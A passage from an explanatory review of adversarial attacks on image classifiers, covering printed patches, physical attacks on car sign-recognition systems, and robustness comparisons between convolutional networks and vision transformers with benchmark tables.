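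Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge could mislead a network. The pieces in the 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so only about a third of all 17-pixel squares in the shuffled image lie entirely within one piece. The edges would therefore disturb even a network that used no region wider than 17 pixels, and they may account for part of ResNet-50's loss.

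Geirhos et al. and Burgert et al. disagree about what kind of local evidence matters most, but both find that training can reduce a CNN's dependence on it. This fits the idea that a patch succeeds by supplying strong local evidence for the wrong class. But neither group attacked its networks with patches. The network trained on repainted images did better under noise and contrast changes, which is different from resisting patches.

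### Printed patches and road signs

Patches matter for security because an attacker can print them. In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, VGG16 identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. The patch worked less well on a commercial recognition app, whose network the researchers had not used when making the patch. To work on the app, the patch had to fill a large part of the picture.

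A driver-assistance system has to find a road sign before it can classify it, so an attacker can also try to hide the sign from the detector. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, adapted classifiers with small receptive fields to defend against this. Their system compares the boxes drawn by an ordinary detector with a more robust map of where objects are, and raises an alarm if the map contains something that no box covers. For certified objects, it guarantees either a detection or an alarm, and it lowers performance on ordinary images by less than 1%.

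*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Until recently, such tests covered one car at a time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from best-selling brands in the United States for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

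They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, and made two versions of each using different publicly available detectors. They tested these on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, using only the signs each car could recognize. They ran each of the 30 combinations of attack version, car and sign three times. The car missed the sign every time in two combinations and recognized it every time in the other 28. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to detectors they had not been designed for.

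Both successes involved stop signs and the same car model. One came from an attack whose original paper reported a transfer rate of 18.9%. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars. Laboratory success rates therefore did not predict which attacks would work on the road. A low average success rate also doesn't mean that every car is safe, since two attacks worked every time on one model.

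The tests took place on a rooftop car park in sunny weather, at 5 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts all sales of five brands, and for four of those brands they tested only one model.

They suggest that memory in the cars' software explains part of the gap. In three of the four car models, the system kept a sign in memory until the car had passed it, even when the researchers showed the sign for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack succeeds independently at each with a probability of 90%, it hides the sign only 35% of the time. Making the car detect a sign that isn't there is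 easier because one false detection is enough. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, that attack succeeds 65% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for this kind of memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. But memory cannot explain the differences between the cars, because the model that two attacks fooled remembers signs, and the only model without this memory resisted all six versions of the attacks.

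## Comparisons between convolutional networks and vision transformers

If convolution itself brings the decision boundary close to images, networks without it should be harder to fool. Vision transformers are a natural test because they are about as accurate as CNNs but use attention in place of most of the convolution. In early comparisons, the transformers were harder to fool. When researchers matched the training more closely, the transformers' advantage against faint changes shrank, and they did worse than CNNs against small optimized patches.

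### How a vision transformer works

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square tiles. With tiles 16 pixels wide, a 224×224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. A linear layer converts the 768 values in each tile into a list of features and adds a learned code for the tile's position. A series of attention layers then mixes the tiles. Each layer computes a score Z_ij for every pair of tiles i and j, and turns the scores into weights:

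α_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σₖ exp(Z_ik).

The weights for each tile add up to 1, and the tile's new features are a weighted sum of the features of all tiles. Information can therefore cross the whole image in one layer, whereas a CNN with 3×3 filters needs many. An extra entry, the class token, collects information from the tiles in the same way, and the last layer computes the logits from it. In a name such as ViT-B/16, B indicates the size of the network and 16 is the width of the tiles in pixels.

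A vision transformer (ViT) is a poor stand-in for a network with no shift invariance. Like a CNN, it shares weights across positions. In a ViT with 16×16-pixel patches, applying the same linear layer to every patch is equivalent to convolving the image with 16×16 filters at a stride of 16, and the later layers also apply the same weights to every patch. If an image shifts circularly by 16 pixels, the patches move but keep their contents, so only the position embeddings can change the output. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch, but trained transformers such as DINOv2 and OpenCLIP withstand it about as well as CNNs do.

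### Less consistent and more robust

Singla and colleagues expected networks with less shift invariance to be more robust, and their comparison of architectures on ImageNet was consistent with this. They attacked two ViTs and two BiT networks, which are modified ResNets. All four were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of photographs, and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes.

| Network | Shift consistency (%) |
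|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 78.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.5 |
| BiT-ResNet-50 | 87.2 |
| BiT-ResNet-101 | 88.3 |

The two transformers were much more robust to small perturbations than the two CNNs. Singla and colleagues conjecture that this difference is linked to shift invariance.

AlexNet, the least consistent and most robust of the ImageNet CNNs tested, has almost the same consistency as ViT-B/32. Its lack of batch normalization, a rescaling of features that some researchers blame for adversarial vulnerability, cannot fully explain its robustness, because AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks without batch normalization. Lower consistency also accompanied greater robustness on CIFAR-10, where AlexNet had a consistency of 34.8%, a sparse fully connected network 29.2%, and the ResNets more than 75%. AlexNet and the fully connected network were less accurate than the ResNets on unaltered images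 but lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger.

Comparing BiT networks with ViTs does not isolate the effect of convolution, because BiT networks also use group normalization and weight standardization, which keep features and weights in a standard range, and ViTs use neither. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested these techniques on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A patch attack fooled the network on 51.3% of images with weight standardization alone and on 71.1% with both techniques, though accuracy on unattacked images was nearly the same. The attack used patches rather than faint changes, but the result shows that normalization can greatly change a CNN's robustness even when the convolutions stay the same.

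A comparison within one architecture would be cleaner. For their shift tests, Michaeli and Soudry used unmodified, adaptive and alias-free versions of the XCiT transformer. These versions differ in consistency but share most of their design, so attacking all three would test the conjecture without switching from a CNN to a transformer.

Caro and colleagues tested whether convolution affects the spatial frequencies of adversarial perturbations. They used pretrained ImageNet networks from a public library and, as in their tests on small images, computed the half-power frequency of the perturbations. This frequency was highest for pure CNNs and lower for ViTs. Hybrids of convolution and attention fell in between, as did networks that apply fully connected layers to tiles.

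Perturbations for ViTs with 32-pixel tiles had more low-frequency energy than those for ViTs with 16-pixel or 8-pixel tiles. This agrees with the argument about small filters, since the first layer of a ViT is in effect a filter as wide as a tile. But changing the tile width also changes the number of tiles, from 784 at 8 pixels to 49 at 32, so the attention layers change too. The frequency of a perturbation also does not determine its size.

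### Matching the training

Many early studies compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, to ViT-B, with about 86 million, and trained the two differently. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 to a smaller transformer, DeiT-S, with about 22 million weights. They trained both for 100 passes through ImageNet, after which DeiT-S had an accuracy of 76.8% and ResNet-50 had 76.9%.

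With ordinary training, the transformer DeiT-S was slightly more robust than the convolutional ResNet-50. When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of the step between adjacent values in an 8-bit image, DeiT-S classified 22.1% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 17.8%. At 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, both scored 0.0%, so a faint change could still push practically every image across the transformer's decision boundary.

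Adversarial training first seemed to widen the gap. Then Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU in ResNet-50 with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use.

| Network | Activation | Unaltered images (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 |

Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function closed a nine-point gap under AutoAttack between a convolutional network and a vision transformer, without changing the convolutions. Bai and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoothness, because the kink in ReLU weakens adversarial training.

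The outcome also depends on how the transformer is trained. With a CNN's usual optimizer and without strong data augmentation, DeiT-S reached only 31.9% accuracy under PGD, about the same as the ReLU network. With strong augmentation from the start, its adversarial training failed almost completely. Bai and colleagues fixed this by phasing the augmentation in over the first ten passes through the training data. The transformer's optimizer caused ResNet-50's adversarial training to collapse. Because no single recipe suited both networks, even this careful comparison only partly matched their training.

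Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to this kind of matched training. Cutting DeiT's training from 300 passes to 100 and dropping some of its techniques made it perform well below its best. They prefer to train each design in its own standard way before comparing them. That is more useful to someone choosing a network, but it makes the cause of any difference harder to identify.

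Neither method isolates shift invariance, because a ResNet and a ViT differ in filter width, the range over which they combine information, normalization, activation functions and the use of position codes. Still, the collapse of DeiT-S at 4/255 shows that convolution isn't the only source of nearby boundaries, and the GELU result shows that a CNN need not be less robust than a transformer of the same size. The padding experiment on MNIST is better evidence of how much invariance contributes, despite its tiny images, because it changed only one property.

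Part of Singla and colleagues' conjecture could also still be true. It concerned networks with ordinary training, but Bai and colleagues tried GELU only with adversarial training. The four-point gap at a limit of 0.001 therefore remains unexplained.

### Patches and tiles

Two matched studies of patch attacks reached opposite results. In one, Bai and colleagues used an attack that covers up to 10% of an image with pieces of texture from a fixed collection. The transformer DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the attacked images correctly, and ResNet-50 classified 19.7%. DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding another kind of augmentation raised it to 52.4%. Differences in augmentation were therefore enough to explain the transformer's lead.

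Gu and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 in the same way and found the transformer much more vulnerable to their attack. The attack replaced whole 16×16-pixel tiles, each 0.5% of the image, and optimized the new pixels separately for every image. The table shows the percentage of images whose predicted label changed, among those both networks had classified correctly.

| Tiles attacked | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
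|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| 2 | 59.3 | 95.4 |
| 4 | 87.2 | 100 |

The transformer did better than ResNet-50 when Gu and colleagues instead corrupted tiles with noise, blur and similar damage. With 96 of the 196 tiles corrupted, the transformer's label changed on 7.4% of images, compared with 18.2% for ResNet-50. This may explain the disagreement with Bai and colleagues, who used ready-made textures that were less closely fitted to the network than optimized pixels are.

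Attention can account for both results. In a plain average over 196 tiles, each tile has a weight of 0.5%, whatever it contains. Attention makes the weight depend on the content. If one tile's score is 6 higher than all the others, its weight is e⁶/(e⁶ + 195), or 67%. A network can learn to give a blurred tile almost no weight, but an attacker can look for pixels that give a tile nearly all the weight. In a CNN with global average pooling, the attacker can make a cell's features extreme but cannot change the cell's weight in the average.

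Measurements of the gradient support this explanation. In attacked images, the patch held 2.0% of the total absolute gradient in DeiT-S, about four times what it would hold if the gradient were spread evenly, but only 0.4% in ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues also tried dividing all attention scores by a constant before computing the weights. In the example above, dividing by 2 lowers the tile's weight from 67% to 9%. Scaling down the scores this way made the transformer more robust to patches and rarely reduced its accuracy on unaltered images.

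Tests of other designs suggest that ViTs are more vulnerable to patches than CNNs because they use attention across the whole image, not because they lack convolution. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, was about as robust to patches as the CNNs. LeViT, a hybrid, fell between the CNNs and the ViTs. MLP-Mixer, which splits the image into tiles but has no attention, changed its label on 31.4% of images, close to ResNet-50's 30.6%.

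A patch can work without lining up with a tile. When Gu and colleagues optimized patches at random positions, with patches allowed to overlap several tiles, the success rate against DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, but the transformer was still more vulnerable than the CNN. Moving a patch after it has been optimized weakens the attack more. The next table gives success rates for the smaller pair of networks after the patch is moved.

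| Distance moved | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 16 pixels (one tile) | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| 32 pixels (two tiles) | 0.6 | 18.2 |

Moving the patch by one pixel disabled it in both networks, as in earlier experiments by Karmon and colleagues. When it moved by exactly one tile, the transformer processed it with the same weights as before, and the patch still worked fairly often. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes the need for exact alignment as a serious obstacle to real attacks, since a printed patch rarely lines up with the tile grid.

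The experiments of Ozbulak and colleagues left open whether the centre of a photograph is more sensitive because the subject is there. Gu and colleagues help to answer this by testing photographs whose main subject was in a corner. Patches in the centre still fooled the ResNet more often than patches in the corners, so the position itself matters. They suggest that central pixels can influence more of the network's units. In a fully shift-invariant CNN, the sensitive region would follow the subject, so this weakness reflects a departure from invariance, probably at the padded borders. DeiT was about equally vulnerable at every position, even when the subject was in the centre.

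*Patch-Fool* (2022) confirmed that transformers can be weaker than CNNs against an attack on a single tile. It also found that the ranking depends on how many pixels in each tile the attack changes and how strongly. Transformers can be more robust than CNNs to other sparse attacks. In L1 tests by Shirian and colleagues, ViT-B/16 was harder to fool than ResNet-50, with or without a cap on each value.

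### Modern CNNs and very large filters

ConvNeXt, the modernized CNN from the shift tests, adopts many of the transformers' design choices but has no attention. Pinto and colleagues compared two CNNs, ConvNeXt and BiT, with two transformers, ViT and Swin, on unusual photographs, misleading backgrounds and other natural difficulties. Neither type was clearly better overall. For example, replacing a background from the correct class with one from a random class lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for ConvNeXt-B, 4.3 for ViT-B/16 and 4.5 for Swin-B.

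In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either part was enough to determine the label. Both kinds of network learned to use the digit and ignore the photograph. Randomizing the photographs left accuracy above 95%, while randomizing the digits reduced it to about 50%, which is chance for two classes. The transformers relied on one simple region of the image even though they can connect distant parts of it.

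Bai and colleagues attributed DeiT-S's lead on corrupted and unusual photographs to attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes this, finding that CNNs with design elements taken from transformers can match or outperform transformers on images unlike the training set.

Very large filters give a CNN some of a transformer's reach while keeping weight sharing, so they offer another way to test the role of convolution. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied RepLKNet, which has filters up to 31×31. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, with AlexNet's error set at 100, RepLKNet's error was 36.5, compared with 45.5 for ViT-L/16, 58.3 for a BiT network and 76.7 for ResNet-50. RepLKNet was also more accurate than ViT and ResNet under gradient attacks, both with larger perturbations and with more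 attack steps.

A network that shares weights over all positions therefore need not be less robust than a transformer. The result also fits the view of Caro and colleagues that the fragility comes from combining weight sharing with small filters. The evidence is weaker for adversarial robustness than for robustness to corruptions, because the PGD attacks with larger perturbations took only five steps and could have missed many successful changes. RepLKNet also differs from ResNet-50 in more than its filters, and the benefit of wider filters vanished after adversarial training in the controlled experiments of Gavrikov and Keuper.

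### Adversarially trained networks in current benchmarks

On ImageNet, the best adversarially trained CNNs and transformers are now nearly equally robust. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) give results for 21 networks on the same 1,000 photographs. The table shows the accuracy of a selection of these networks under AutoAttack at 4/255. A convolutional stem is a short stack of small convolutions at the start of the network. In a ViT, it replaces the single layer that reads the tiles.

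| Network | Type | Weights (millions) | Unaltered images (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | CNN | 198 | 78.1 | 60.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | CNN | 89 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| Swin-B, best version | Transformer | 88 | 77.6 | 57.7 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Hybrid | 87 | 76.8 | 56.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
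| XCiT-L12 | Hybrid | 104 | 75.8 | 49.6 |
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 45 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| Swin-B, weakest version | Transformer | 88 | 75.3 | 38.8 |

Swin-L leads the best ConvNeXt-L by 18 photographs out of 1,000. The two versions of Swin-B have the same architecture and size, but their scores differ by 19 points, far more than any gap between the best CNN and the best transformer of similar size. This agrees with Paiton and colleagues' finding that training affects the decision boundary more than architecture does. ResNet-101's low score is also hard to interpret because, as Reznik and colleagues note, it was trained on a shorter schedule and with weaker augmentation than ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

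The networks with convolutional stems allow a closer comparison, because in 2023 Singh, Croce and Hein developed one training scheme for both ConvNeXt and ViT. Reznik and colleagues report that the ConvNeXt-B trained this way leads the ViT-B by 2.5 points, and the smallest ConvNeXt leads the smallest ViT by 0.6. Singh, Croce and Hein also found that a convolutional stem made networks more robust to L1 and L2 perturbations, which their training had not included. If convolution itself were the problem, adding it to a transformer should have made the transformer less robust.

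CNNs have long led on small images. In April 2026, a WideResNet ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained networks. It classified 73.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, after training with 300 million synthetic images. The highest-ranked network with attention layers, XCiT-L12, was 44th with 57.6%. A WideResNet also ranked first for CIFAR-100, with 42.7%.

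That ranking understates what transformers can do. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViTs with tiles two pixels wide and added synthetic images. Their largest network reached 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 44.1% on CIFAR-100, above the RobustBench leader on each dataset, but it needed 10,000 passes through the training data. With 2,000 passes each, a smaller ViT scored 71.3% and a WideResNet 70.7%.

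The choice of optimizer affected the ViT much more than the CNN. The ViT classified 75.1% of unaltered images correctly when trained with the standard optimizer for WideResNets and 94.4% with a newer one called Lion. A smaller WideResNet was almost equally robust with either. To test the effect of training data, Wu and colleagues trained the smaller ViT on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD. It classified 56.9% of the attacked images correctly after training on real images alone and 73.8% when nine tenths of the training images were synthetic. This improvement of 17 points was much larger than the gain from replacing the WideResNet with a ViT at equal training length, which was less than one point.
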